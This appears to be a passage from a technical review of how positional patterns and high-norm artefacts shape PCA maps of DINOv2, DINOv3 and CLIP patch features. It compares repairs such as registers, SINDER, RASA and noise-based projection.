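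DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in its encoding, training data and teacher size. One alternative explanation is the combination of RoPE with several unrotated tokens. When Mannes and colleagues blocked attention from patches to DINOv3's [CLS] token and four registers, the correlation between feature similarity and grid distance fell from 0.95 to 0.19 at the fifth layer, and from 0.85 to 0.54 at the last. In the three RoPE classifiers, which have only one unrotated token each, the correlation had returned to about its normal level by the last layer. Blocking attention also removes anything else these tokens supply, so the result doesn't establish that the combination is responsible. Measuring the noise index in the 7-billion-parameter model just before and just after Gram anchoring began would test the effect of Gram anchoring directly, since the encoding would be the same both times.

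## How much of a PCA map is position and how much is content?

Positional patterns remain in the final layer of DINOv2 and DINOv3, and a PCA map of a photograph mixes them with variation due to content. Two studies of this mixture report results that seem to conflict but can both be true. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) projected positional directions out of DINOv2's features, and the PCA map stayed smooth and still followed the object. Lin and colleagues found that the positional directions they had identified on white noise hold most of the variance on photographs. A map can be smooth for reasons other than position, so its smoothness is weak evidence of how the variance is divided. The studies also used different vectors from the network and defined the positional directions differently.

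### Removing position leaves the map smooth

Fel and colleagues tested whether position could explain why neighbouring patches in a PCA map tend to have similar colours. For every layer of DINOv2 Base with registers, they trained a linear classifier to predict which of the 256 grid positions a patch feature came from, using a million ImageNet images. They used the classifier's weight vectors, one per position, as the positional directions.

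The classifier was almost perfect up to layer 8, after which its accuracy collapsed. The weight vectors pointed in many different directions in early layers but lay close to a plane in the final layers. When Fel and colleagues fitted a PCA to one image at a time, the positional directions correlated on average with the third and fifth components rather than the first two. They also trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 components on the same features. Three of its components were active across the whole dataset, at fairly low strength, and marked the left, right and bottom of the image.

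They then removed the component of each patch feature along the classifier's directions and fitted a new PCA. In the published example of a rabbit photograph, the colours still change smoothly and follow the animal's outline. Position is therefore not necessary for a smooth map. This is plausible because neighbouring patches of a photograph often show the same surface and attention mixes information between them.

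But the test can't show how much of the original map was positional. The new PCA finds the strongest directions among those that remain, and the colour scaling stretches each to the full range. The second map would look just as vivid whether the projection had removed 5 per cent of the variance or 60 per cent.

The projection may also leave some positional information in the features, because a classifier gives more weight to directions in which content interferes less, and position may have a larger effect in other directions. Suppose position shifts the features equally along two perpendicular directions, and content has a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second. The best linear classifier gives the second direction nine times the weight of the first. Projecting out the classifier's direction then leaves about 62 per cent of the length of the positional shift, nearly all of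 it along the first direction.

### Most of the variance lies along the noise directions

Lin and colleagues measured the share of variance directly. They took the directions in which a white-noise image produces spatially coherent patterns and computed how much of the variation in a photograph's attention keys lies along them. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the keys and $P$ the projection onto those directions, the share is

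$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

The analysis averages over 500 photographs from the VOC07 dataset. In DINOv2 Base, 62 of the 768 directions (8 per cent) account for 53 per cent of the variance. In DINOv3 Base, 13 directions (2 per cent) account for 65 per cent. In DINO, the corresponding directions account for little more of the variance than they would if it were spread evenly across all directions.

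The same fraction applies to squared distances between patches. The average squared distance between two keys is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, which is the sum of a part along the noise directions and a part perpendicular to them. So in DINOv3 Base, about two thirds of the average squared distance between patches of a photograph lies along 13 directions that Lin and colleagues found without using any photographs.

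The patch-level loss raises this share, just as it strengthens the pattern on noise. Lin and colleagues trained two small models from scratch and report that the share exceeded an even spread by 21 percentage points with the patch-level loss and by 6 without it.

The directions identified from noise account for 65 per cent of DINOv3's variation, but position may not cause all of it, because a photograph's content can vary along these directions too. As before, each key is an overall average plus a positional part $a_p$ and a content part $c_p$. The cross terms cancel when averaged over images, so the variance along the noise directions is the variance of $Pa_p$ plus that of $Pc_p$. The reported share includes both, so it is an upper limit on what position contributes along these directions. Position may also contribute along others.

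Another experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some idea of how far the leading directions on photographs overlap with content. They computed the principal directions of the keys on photographs instead of noise and removed as many of them as there were noise directions. They then scored the object-finding method TokenCut by the percentage of images in which its box matched a real object with an overlap of at least half. For DINOv3 Base, the removal raised the score from 42.5 to 59.1 per cent, so the 13 leading directions had hindered TokenCut more than they helped it. For DINOv2 Base, removing 62 directions lowered the score from 47.7 to 30.1 per cent, so those directions must have contained much of the information TokenCut needs. The improvement doesn't clearly extend to the other DINOv3 sizes, since the score hardly changed for Small and rose by only 1.5 points for Large.

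The share also varies between attention heads in the same layer. In DINOv3 Base, the noise directions hold 68 to 85 per cent of the squared length of the keys in five heads, but 36 to 46 per cent in the other seven. In DINOv2 Base, they hold 44 to 66 per cent in every head. A map of the keys from one DINOv3 head could therefore look much more positional than a map from another.

### Injecting DINOv3's pattern into DINO

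These shares matter if they change which patches the model treats as similar. To test this, Lin and colleagues transferred the pattern to DINO Base, which doesn't have the problem and finds objects well, with a TokenCut score of 68.7 per cent on VOC07. They took DINOv3 Base's response to noise along its 13 directions, resized it to each photograph's patch grid, and added it to DINO's keys in increasing amounts.

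DINO got worse at finding objects as the added pattern grew. When the pattern's share of the variance was close to its share in DINOv3, DINO did as badly as DINOv3. An added pattern needs nearly twice the variance of the original features to make up 65 per cent of the total.

A control experiment shuffled the pattern across patches before adding it, which kept its directions and share of the variance but destroyed its spatial layout. At the same share, the shuffled pattern did as much harm as the original. The damage therefore came from the amount of variance unrelated to the image, whether or not that variance formed smooth waves.

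The control also shows why the smoothness of a PCA map is a poor guide to the positional share of the features. The original pattern would probably appear as broad waves and the shuffled one as speckle, although TokenCut fails equally with both. The map that Fel and colleagues made after removing positional directions was also smooth, so a smooth map can come from features with a small positional share as well as a large one.

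The injection establishes that such a pattern is sufficient to cause the failure, but DINOv3 could have other problems as well. Changing the strength of the pattern within DINOv2 and DINOv3 gives more direct evidence. Lin and colleagues multiplied the keys' coordinates along the noise directions by a factor $\gamma$, which changes the share to

$$\rho(\gamma) = \frac{\gamma^2\rho}{\gamma^2\rho + 1-\rho}$$

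Object discovery got worse as $\gamma$ rose above 1 and improved as it fell below 1, with most of the improvement between 1 and 0.5. By the formula, halving the coordinates reduces the share from 65 to about 32 per cent in DINOv3 Base, and from 53 to about 22 per cent in DINOv2 Base. The keys therefore still contained the information about objects, but variation along the noise directions outweighed it.

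### Keys are more positional than outputs

Fel and colleagues examined patch features, which are a layer's outputs, whereas Lin and colleagues reported shares for the last layer's keys. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) compared keys, queries, values and outputs in ten models. They pooled patches from many images, grouped them with k-means clustering, and checked whether the clusters followed the patches' content or their position in the grid.

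In models trained to predict masked patches, including DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE, position dominated the keys and queries. In MAE, for instance, keys from the bottom-left corner fell into the same cluster in every image shown. DINO's keys followed content much more closely. The keys and queries of the masked-prediction models also matched the labelled content much less closely than most other vectors compared.

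The outputs still contain positional information. Yu and colleagues found strong artefacts along the image borders in the outputs of DINOv3 Large, even after the final LayerNorm. When Lin and colleagues repeated their correction on outputs, object discovery improved in all six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, though by less than with keys. The 53 and 65 per cent shares therefore shouldn't be applied to an ordinary PCA map of outputs, where the positional share is probably smaller but not negligible.

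### Fitting many images together can bring position forward

Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations*, also studied outputs, but they found that some of the leading components in DINOv2, DINOv3, iBOT and MAE reflected position, separating left from right or top from bottom. They found no such pattern in DINO or DeiT-III.

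They identified these components by comparing photographs with synthetic images made of noise and random smooth gradients. For a given component and grid position, let $P$ be the fraction of photographs in which the component's response is positive, and $Q$ the same fraction for synthetic images. The score at that position is

$$s = \frac{2\,[PQ + (1-P)(1-Q)]}{\sqrt{P^2+(1-P)^2}+\sqrt{Q^2+(1-Q)^2}}$$

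The score is 1 if the response at each position has the same sign in every photograph and every synthetic image, and about 0.71 if it is positive half the time in both. Every model trained with masked prediction had at least two components that scored above 0.75, while DINO and DeiT-III had none. This threshold is not very strict, since a component reaches it if, at every position, its usual sign occurs in 68 per cent of photographs and 68 per cent of synthetic images. The score ignores the size of the response, so it can't be converted into a share of the variance.

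Fel and colleagues linked position in DINOv2 to the third and fifth components, but they fitted a separate PCA to each image, while Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues fitted one PCA to all of ImageNet. Pooling images can move position up the ranking of components without making it any stronger, so the two findings may not conflict.

Suppose position accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in every photograph, always along the same direction, and the main contrast in the content accounts for 30 per cent. In a separate fit, content comes first. Now pool many photographs whose main contrasts lie along ten different perpendicular directions. Each of those directions receives only 3 per cent of the variance on average, but position keeps its 10 per cent and comes first. (Differences between the images' average features complicate the sum, but they too spread over many directions.)

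Position may therefore account for more of the map when PCA is fitted jointly to varied images. The effect should be weaker with a few images of the same category, as in Oquab and colleagues' maps, because the main contrasts in those images can share a direction in feature space.

### Position shows more on unfamiliar images

The share of variance due to position also depends on the image. If position contributes a variance of 1 and content a variance of 4, position accounts for 20 per cent of the total. On an image where content contributes only 1, the same positional pattern accounts for half.

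In PCA maps made by Pawlowsky and colleagues, images of dogs mostly separated into heads and bodies. Positional patterns were more of a problem on a satellite photograph and worse still on electron micrographs, with edge effects in DINOv2 and gradients in DINOv3. The researchers suggest that features vary less with content when an image is unlike the training data, so the positional part stands out more. Their examples fit this explanation, but they did not measure the variance due to content and the variance due to position separately.

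Positional patterns are also easy to recognise as false in micrographs. *AutoRASOR* points out that a material's texture means the same thing in the top-right corner as in the bottom-left, so its features should be the same in both places.

### Scaling the channels makes the gradients fainter

Pawlowsky and colleagues remade the maps after rescaling every channel to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The positional gradients became fainter, especially on micrographs, but did not disappear from the features.

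Suppose that four of DINOv2 Small's 384 channels have steep gradients and together account for 20 per cent of the variance. After scaling, every channel has the same variance, so these four account for only about 1 per cent. They then have much less influence on the PCA directions, even though each channel still has the same gradient. Scaling could have the opposite effect if position were spread over many low-variance channels, because it would give those channels more weight.

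Positional gradients can still affect clustering after scaling. Pawlowsky and colleagues standardised the channels in the same way and ran k-means on all 384. The DINOv2 clusters still divided some images, including one of bubbles and one of a metal alloy, vertically or from the centre outwards. Pawlowsky and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, and on ordinary photographs the clusters from different models were similar.

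They therefore call PCA maps "imperfect tools". A linear probe can compensate for the scaling by changing its weights, so with enough training patches it could predict position as well as before. If the three components in a map show no gradient, that is weak evidence that the features don't contain one.

### Some gradients are real

Photographs usually have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so a model that recognised both but had no positional pattern would still produce a top-to-bottom gradient in many maps.

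Yu and colleagues measured this effect in the labels of COCO-Stuff, a dataset in which people have marked both objects and backgrounds. They used the normalised mutual information between grid position $P$ and class $C$:

$$I'(P,C) = \frac{I(P;C)}{H(C)}$$

Here $H(C)$ is the uncertainty about a pixel's class, and $I(P;C)$ is how much knowing the pixel's position reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if position gives no information about class and 1 if it determines the class. The human labels scored above 0, even though Yu and colleagues chose COCO-Stuff because its content depends less on position than content in other common datasets. But clusters of keys from the masked-prediction models depended on position considerably more than the labels did, so the layout of photographs can't account for the whole effect.

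How much of a map is attributed to position depends on how a study defines position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* averages over photographs, so its measure of position includes content that usually appears in the same place, such as sky at the top. The classifier that Fel and colleagues trained on photographs could also use the sky to recognise the top rows. Using white noise avoids this problem, but a network may respond differently to noise than to photographs. Neither approach gives a single correct division between position and content.

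Pawlowsky and colleagues found a vertical gradient that probably comes from content, in maps of a dog photograph whose sharpness changes from top to bottom because of the camera's depth of field. The gradient appears in the map from the original DINOv2 and in the map from their ALiBi version, which has little positional pattern of its own. On micrographs, a probe could not predict coordinates from the ALiBi version's features ($R^2$ of −0.06). On photographs of textures, $R^2$ was 0.26, perhaps because some of them have real gradients in colour, contrast or depth.

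## Do registers and similar repairs clear the map?

Registers remove the high-norm patches, which also removes the isolated specks in a PCA map. Several methods that need less compute have much the same effect on a model that is already trained. None of these repairs is designed to remove positional patterns, which can become more visible once high-norm patches no longer take up a principal component.

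### Training with registers

A register is a learned vector that joins the sequence next to the [CLS] token. With $R$ registers, and leaving out the positional encoding, the input to the first layer becomes

$$[x_{cls};\; r_1;\dots;\; r_R;\; x_1E;\dots;\; x_NE]$$

The vectors $r_1,\dots,r_R$ start out the same for every image. They exchange information with the patches in every attention step, and the network discards them after the last layer. No loss applies to their outputs, so they can learn any role that improves the network's other outputs. An earlier language model, the Memory Transformer, used such tokens to improve translation.

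Darcet and colleagues trained DeiT-III, OpenCLIP and DINOv2 with and without registers. With registers, none of the three had high-norm patches at the output. In DINOv2, the high norms and the information about the whole image had moved to the registers. On the Aircraft dataset, a classifier identified the type of aircraft 73.3 per cent of the time from a high-norm patch in a model without registers, and 71.1 per cent of the time from the register in a model with one.

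"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares DINOv2 Large models trained with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 registers. A single register removed the visible artefacts from the attention maps and brought most of the benefit for segmentation and depth estimation. Performance on those two tasks peaked at an intermediate number of registers, while ImageNet classification kept improving as more were added. The paper settles on four, which add less than 2 per cent to the computation.

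The table gives their results without and with registers. Segmentation on the ADE20k dataset is measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Lower scores are better for depth on NYUd. The LOST column gives the percentage of VOC 2007 images in which LOST's box matched an object.

| Model | ImageNet | ADE20k | NYUd depth error | LOST |
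|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III Base | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 Large | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

With registers, DINOv2 gains 20 points on LOST but only 1.3 on segmentation. The segmentation score comes from a linear layer trained on labelled images, and this layer can learn to compensate for a few odd patches. LOST has no training step. It links patches whose features have positive similarity, starts from the patch with the fewest links, and grows an object from there. A high-norm patch that resembles hardly anything else in the image can easily become the starting point, which makes the predicted bounding box wrong. Even with registers, DINOv2 remains below the 61.9 per cent that LOST reached with the original DINO.

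Adding registers made OpenCLIP's LOST results slightly worse on three datasets. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on OpenCLIP's attention values, which are largely free of the outliers even without registers. That explains why registers didn't help, but not why the results got worse.

The most direct evidence for PCA maps is a set of images showing only the first component, with colours covering three standard deviations either side of the mean. The maps from all three models have specks without registers and are visibly cleaner with them.

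Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed that registers clean the attention maps of the giant DINOv2. They also compared the released DINOv2 models on ImageNet and found that those with registers were 0.4 to 0.7 points more accurate at every size. The gain was 0.5 points for Small and 0.4 for Base, but neither model has a separate group of high-norm patches, so removing such patches can't explain these gains. The extra tokens may help in some other way, or the difference may come from the separate training runs.

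### Test-time registers

Registers normally have to be present from the start of training, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Jiang and colleagues instead add one to a trained model without changing its weights. Their method relies on "register neurons" in the feed-forward layers. Each neuron in these layers computes an activation for each token and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that activation, to the token. A few neurons with very large activations can therefore make a token's vector long and point it in much the same direction each time.

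To find these neurons, they run a set of $M$ images through the model and mark the set $O_I$ of high-norm patches in each image $I$. For every neuron $n$ in the layers up to the point where the outliers appear, they compute the average activation on those patches:

$$\bar a_n = \frac1M\sum_I \frac{1}{|O_I|}\sum_{p\in O_I} a_n(I,p)$$

The neurons with the highest averages are the register neurons. Jiang and colleagues used 10 in OpenCLIP Base and 45 in DINOv2 Large. They then append one extra token, initially all zeros, and change each register neuron's activations as the image passes through:

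$$a_n(\text{extra token}) \leftarrow \max_p a_n(p), \qquad a_n(p) \leftarrow 0 \ \text{ for every patch } p$$

Moving the large activations of register neurons to an extra token makes that token the outlier and leaves the patches with ordinary norms. The same edit can create outliers on any chosen patches, even in the shape of a heart. Copying equally large activations into randomly chosen neurons did not create outliers, so the effect must depend on the fixed vectors that register neurons add as well as on the size of the activations.

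In DINOv2 Large, the LOST score on VOC 2007 rose from 32.2 to 53.8 per cent, close to the 56.2 per cent of the model trained with registers. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3 per cent. OpenCLIP's LOST score hardly changed, from 30.8 to 30.9 per cent. One extra token was enough, and spreading the activations over five made little difference to what the other tokens received from them.

Another experiment shows why it's better to stop outliers from forming than to hide them in the finished map. CLIP often misclassifies a photograph that has the name of a different object written on it. Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches containing the writing, and the success rate of this attack fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent. Painting over the text lowered it to 7.6 per cent. A patch that becomes an outlier thus loses most of its influence as a piece of the image. Clipping the colour scale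 of a PCA map can't recover what the patch showed, but moving the outlier elsewhere before it forms may preserve that information.

The method requires a norm threshold to identify outliers, so it suits models with a distinct high-norm group. It would identify few outliers in DINOv2 Base.

### SINDER's repair

Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model's weights instead. As their analysis linked the direction of high-norm patches to the leading singular vector of the accumulated weights, they use this direction, $\nu_i$ for layer $i$, to detect defective patches:

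$$l_t = \left|\frac{x_t}{\|x_t\|}\cdot \nu_i\right|$$

A patch counts as defective if its $l_t$ lies more than four standard deviations from the image's average. Its training target $\tilde x_t$ is a weighted average over its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, with more weight on close patches and on those that don't point along $\nu_i$. The loss is the mean distance between defective patches and their targets:

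$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal D}\|x_t-\tilde x_t\|$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the set of defective patches. For each image, the loss applies only at the first layer with at least three of them.

Wang and colleagues fine-tune on only 30,000 unlabelled ImageNet images, which could easily damage the model, so they restrict what can change. They decompose each weight matrix as $USV^\top$, freeze $U$ and $V$, and adjust only the singular values in $S$. They also leave the query and key matrices alone and update only the ten layers before the defect. With these limits, nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 83.5 per cent, the same as before the repair, but it fell to 6.6 per cent when they allowed all singular values and biases to change. The repair took about six hours on one graphics card.

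After the repair, the specks disappear from PCA maps of the giant DINOv2 and the colours vary smoothly. That smoothness calls for some caution, because the repair trains defective patches to match their neighbours rather than to represent their own content. In a clear sky, a patch and its neighbours look nearly the same, but a small bird on a defective patch could be lost. The normal patches around it would not be affected.

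Wang and colleagues also tested segmentation without labels, which depends more directly on how features group together. Using CAUSE on the VOC 2012 dataset, the original giant model scored 55.8 mIoU, the repaired one 62.9, and the one trained with registers 48.9. Using STEGO on aerial images of Potsdam, the scores were 67.0, 70.3 and 61.0, in the same order. The model trained with registers scored lowest in both tests, so removing high-norm patches doesn't guarantee better clusters. They chose some STEGO settings separately for each model but used the default CAUSE settings throughout.

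### Self-distilled registers

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, make no assumption about the norm of a defective patch. They use two copies of a trained model, a frozen teacher and a student with 16 added registers. The teacher processes each image in its original form and in nine altered versions, each shifted at random by up to 15 per cent of the image's width and height, with a 50 per cent chance of a horizontal flip. Chen and colleagues then realign the features with the original image and average them. Artefacts that land on a different part of the scene in each version mostly average out, while the content stays.

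The student receives only the original image and learns to reproduce this average. Training updates only its registers, position table, patch embedding and last layer. Adding the first register most improved the student's match to the teacher's average, and the gains beyond four registers were small.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on several versions of CLIP and on DINOv2 Base. For CLIP, they used the values of the last attention layer as patch features. A linear segmentation probe on VOC 2012 improved from 70.3 to 75.3 mIoU for CLIP and from 84.1 to 84.9 for DINOv2. CLIP's average score on eight text-prompted segmentation tests rose from 32.2 to 41.9, but most of that increase probably comes from the teacher, which used a modified attention step that scores 39.4 by itself.

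They also found that artefacts in CLIP and OpenCLIP tend to have lower norms than the patches around them. This seems to contradict other researchers' finding of high-norm patches in OpenCLIP, but the choice of vectors may explain the difference. If the value projection filters out the direction of a high-norm patch, as Darcet and colleagues suggest, the patch's value vector can be shorter than those of its neighbours, and a search for high norms in a map of values would miss it.

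#### What averaging does to positional patterns

Chen and colleagues did not measure positional patterns, but their averaging procedure should weaken some of them. Suppose a feature contains a wave that repeats $k$ times from top to bottom. Away from the borders, averaging over vertical shifts between −0.15 and 0.15 of the image's height multiplies the wave by

$$\frac{\sin(0.3\pi k)}{0.3\pi k}$$

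With the unshifted original included, a single wave keeps about 87 per cent of its strength in the average, and one that repeats four times keeps about 4 per cent. A straight top-to-bottom ramp survives completely, because upward and downward shifts cancel. Each flip reverses a left-to-right ramp, so on average only a tenth of it remains. The teacher's average should therefore contain far less of any fine grid or left-to-right gradient, but nearly all of a top-to-bottom gradient.

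This is a calculation, not a test on real features, and the student may not reproduce the average exactly. The published pictures can't confirm or rule out the result because they use UMAP instead of PCA. UMAP is a non-linear method that mainly preserves which patches are similar to each other.

### How large are the gains?

The table compares the repairs using linear-probe segmentation on ADE20k. The baselines differ in model size and setup, so only the change within a row is informative.

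| Repair | DINOv2 size | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained registers | Large | Jiang and colleagues | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Test-time register | Large | Jiang and colleagues | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Trained registers | giant | Wang and colleagues | 48.8 | 49.0 |
| SINDER | giant | Wang and colleagues | 48.8 | 51.1 |
| Self-distilled registers | Base | Chen and colleagues | 47.8 | 48.7 |

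Both SINDER and trained registers remove the high-norm patches, but SINDER improves the giant model by 2.3 points and trained registers improve it by only 0.2. Much of SINDER's gain may therefore come from something other than removing those patches. Its new singular values affect every patch, not just the defective ones. Self-distilled registers also improve DINOv2 Base, even though it has no separate high-norm group.

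Chen and colleagues also compared their method with Yang and colleagues' method, which subtracts a fixed pattern from the features. Subtracting the pattern gave slightly better segmentation than Chen's method on DINOv2, but on most versions of CLIP it helped little or made results worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that the artefacts stay largely in the same place from image to image in DINOv2 but not in CLIP. Registers therefore leave some positional artefacts for a correction to remove, at least in DINOv2.

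### Does a clean map explain the model's output?

Readers often treat a clean map as a guide to what the model used when it classified an image. Lappe and Giese show that this can fail in large models with registers. In the last attention step, the [CLS] token receives a weighted sum of values from patches and registers:

$$o_{cls} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

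An attention map plots only the weights $a_i$ on the patches. These make up most of the attention in DINOv2 Small and Base, but in Large and giant, more of the attention goes to registers. For some images, the giant model places almost no attention on the patches.

Lappe and Giese then recomputed the [CLS] output using attention to patches only, and again using registers only. They compared each version with the full output by checking whether the same pairs of images were similar. In the Small and Base models, the patch-only version matched almost perfectly. In the giant model it matched poorly, and the register-only version was closer. For one photograph with a clean attention map, the patch contribution had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the full output, so the two were nearly orthogonal. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, and not every image shows such a large gap.

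Patches also contribute only small corrections to the [CLS] output in the giant model without registers, so registers are not the only cause. In that model, the [CLS] output is already nearly complete before the last layer and passes through the skip connection, which adds each layer's input to its output. Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models finish summarising the image early, and that registers merely give them another place to store the summary. They recommend building models without registers or a [CLS] token in the hidden layers, and regularising the patches directly, as SINDER does.

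It is less clear how much of the registers' contribution is specific to the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports, in line with Sun and colleagues, that performance depends on registers having plausible values, not the exact values for each image. Setting them to zero does so much damage because such vectors never occur in normal use. Jiang and colleagues found something similar in OpenCLIP, where adding one key and value, constant across images, to each attention head restored all the zero-shot accuracy lost by silencing the register neurons.

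These findings may be compatible with those of Lappe and Giese. Even if a register's value vector $v_j$ were the same for every image, its weight $a_j$ would still vary, and so would its contribution $a_jv_j$. The registers could then shape the output without storing much information about the image.

A PCA map of the patches shows patch features, not the [CLS] output, so these findings don't make the map wrong, but they limit what one can conclude from it. If the map of a giant model separates a dog's head from its body, the patch features contain that distinction, but the map doesn't show whether the model used it to recognise the dog. In large models, the last layer's patches may have contributed little to the output. Inferences from the patches to the output are better supported in Small and Base.

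### What registers leave in place

Ordinary patches change very little when a model has registers. Darcet and colleagues compared the ordinary patches of a model without registers with all the patches of a model with four registers. A linear probe predicted a patch's exact position 66.3 per cent of the time without registers and 65.8 per cent with them. The pixel reconstruction error was 15.9 without registers and 16.0 with them. So registers neither restore lost local information to ordinary patches nor remove positional information from them.

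Information about the whole image also remains in the background with registers. Shi and colleagues tested how often the patch most similar to the [CLS] output lies on the object, and OpenCLIP scored 39.8 per cent without registers and 37.6 with them. Their proposed method, LaSt-ViT, changes how the network forms its image-level output during training. Instead of using a [CLS] token that attends to every patch, it averages a limited number of patches for each channel, preferring those whose features change little under a smoothing filter along the channels. This raised the score for CLIP to 50.1 per cent and for the original DINO from 44.5 to 69.7. In a supervised model, it also reduced the highest norms.

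The filter is a somewhat odd choice because channels have no natural order, although a network can arrange them to suit the filter during training. Selecting patches at all may matter more than the choice of filter. In one comparison, segmentation on VOC rose from 10.7 mIoU with ordinary attention pooling to 71.9 with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each channel, and to 75.9 with the best version of LaSt-ViT. In PCA maps of a supervised model, LaSt-ViT separated the object from the background and the object's parts from one another. It requires training from scratch, and Shi and colleagues did not test its effect on positional patterns.

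The positional patterns persist in DINOv2 with registers, which still shows weak artefacts and scores high in the coordinate probe of Pawlowsky and colleagues. Lin and colleagues found patterns on white noise that lie along a few directions shared by all patches, and they point out that registers act on only a few tokens. Moving the high-norm vectors out of the image patches therefore does not remove those directions.

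MAE has no registers, and Darcet and colleagues found no artefacts in its PCA maps, which they attribute to its using only a patch-level loss. Its features are still strongly positional. A map without artefacts therefore doesn't rule out a positional pattern, whether or not the model has registers.

Removing high-norm patches can make position more prominent. In the earlier illustration for the giant DINOv2, before the final LayerNorm, the gap between high-norm and normal patches contributed a variance of about 4,360, and the normal patches contributed at most 3,240. If position accounted for a fifth of the normal patches' variance, its share of the total would rise from about 9 per cent to 20 per cent once the high-norm patches were removed. The positional pattern would be no stronger, but it could now appear in one of the three colour channels.

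DINOv3 was trained with registers from the start, and it is the most positional model in both the coordinate probe and the white-noise tests. The registers may even contribute to this, since patches can use these unrotated tokens as fixed reference points.

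## Can the positional part be estimated and removed?

Registers leave positional patterns in place, so removing them takes a separate correction. Most corrections estimate a few directions in feature space and delete or shrink the feature components along them. Denoising Vision Transformers instead fits the pattern using many crops of one image, and ALiBi fine-tuning retrains the model with a positional encoding that can hardly produce the pattern. Some of these methods greatly improve matching between images or object discovery. But none separates position from content cleanly, and some tasks work better when positional information is kept.

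### Finding the directions with a coordinate probe

Zeroing the channels with the clearest positional gradients takes almost no computation, less than any other correction. Pawlowsky and colleagues scored each channel of DINOv2 Small by how well it predicts position and set the top four to zero in every forward pass. However, this works fully only if a few channels hold the pattern, and the pattern is spread over many.

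RASA, short for removal of absolute spatial attributes, doesn't need that assumption. Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025), in *Franca*, developed it for Franca, an open model based on DINOv2's training method. They had sorted patches from COCO photographs into 65,000 clusters and found that many of DINOv2's clusters collected patches from one fixed part of the grid. RASA trains a linear head $W$ with two rows to predict each patch's coordinates $y_i$, scaled from 0 to 1:

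$$\mathcal{L}_{pos} = \frac1n\sum_i \|\sigma(Wx_i) - y_i\|^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The Gram–Schmidt procedure turns the two rows of $W$ into perpendicular vectors $u_r$ and $u_c$ of length one, and each patch feature loses its component along both:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i - (u_r\cdot x_i)\,u_r - (u_c\cdot x_i)\,u_c$$

RASA then trains a new head on what remains, and repeats these steps until the prediction error stops changing. Franca uses eight rounds on Pascal VOC images, so RASA removes at most 16 directions. The removal in each round is a matrix multiplication. The product of all eight matrices can be multiplied into the weights of the last layer, so the corrected model runs as fast as the original.

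Venkataramanan and colleagues report a gain from adding RASA as the last of several changes to DINOv2 Base, but their main comparison combines RASA with fine-tuning at higher resolution. Lin and colleagues tested RASA alone, using TokenCut to find objects in VOC07. RASA raised the score by 5.7, 13.5 and 12.7 points for DINOv3 Small, Base and Large, but only 4.6, 1.9 and 2.8 points for the same sizes of DINOv2. A linear head mainly detects ramps, which may be why RASA works better on DINOv3's smooth waves than on DINOv2, where part of the pattern is a repeating grid.

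### Finding the directions with noise

*INSID3* describes a method that segments an object in a new photograph from one annotated example. It has to match patches between images, where DINOv3's positional pattern causes false matches. To correct this, the method passes one image of random noise through the model and decomposes the resulting features, one row per patch:

$$F_{noise} = U\Sigma V^\top$$

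The first $s$ columns of $V$ form a matrix $B$, and every patch feature of a real photograph then loses its component along them:

$$\tilde x = x - BB^\top x$$

The method assumes that noise has no content, so the strongest directions in the model's response to it must come from position. The decomposition runs once per model, and each photograph then needs only one extra matrix multiplication.

The clearest test uses SPair-71k, a collection of image pairs with matching keypoints, such as the same ear on two different cats. For each keypoint in one image, the prediction is the most similar patch in the other image. The score, PCK at 0.20, is the percentage of predictions within a normalised distance of 0.20 from the correct point.

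| Model | Original features | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| DINOv3 Base | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| DINOv3 Large | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

DINOv2 gains almost nothing, which fits its much weaker positional pattern in cross-image similarity maps. The projection closes the gap between DINOv3 Base and DINOv2 but doesn't put DINOv3 Base ahead. At the stricter distance threshold of 0.05, DINOv3 Base gains 3.1 points instead of 6.6, so many of the corrected matches are near the right point but outside the stricter threshold.

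The method deletes 500 of the 1,024 directions in DINOv3 Large, far more than the 13 spatially coherent directions that Lin and colleagues found in the keys of DINOv3 Base. It must delete fewer in DINOv3 Small, which has only 384 channels. Most of the 500 probably reflect the response to one particular noise image rather than a recurring pattern. Deleting them seems to do little harm to matching, but *INSID3* reports that segmentation stops improving and then gets worse as still more directions are deleted.

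In one experiment directly relevant to PCA maps, researchers fitted a PCA to photographs and matched keypoints using only the leading components. With 32 components, the projected features scored 7.8 points higher than the originals at a distance of 0.10. The advantage shrank to 2.8 points as they kept more components. Position therefore takes up some of the leading components, and removing it leaves more of them for content. A colour map has only three components, so the effect there could be larger or smaller.

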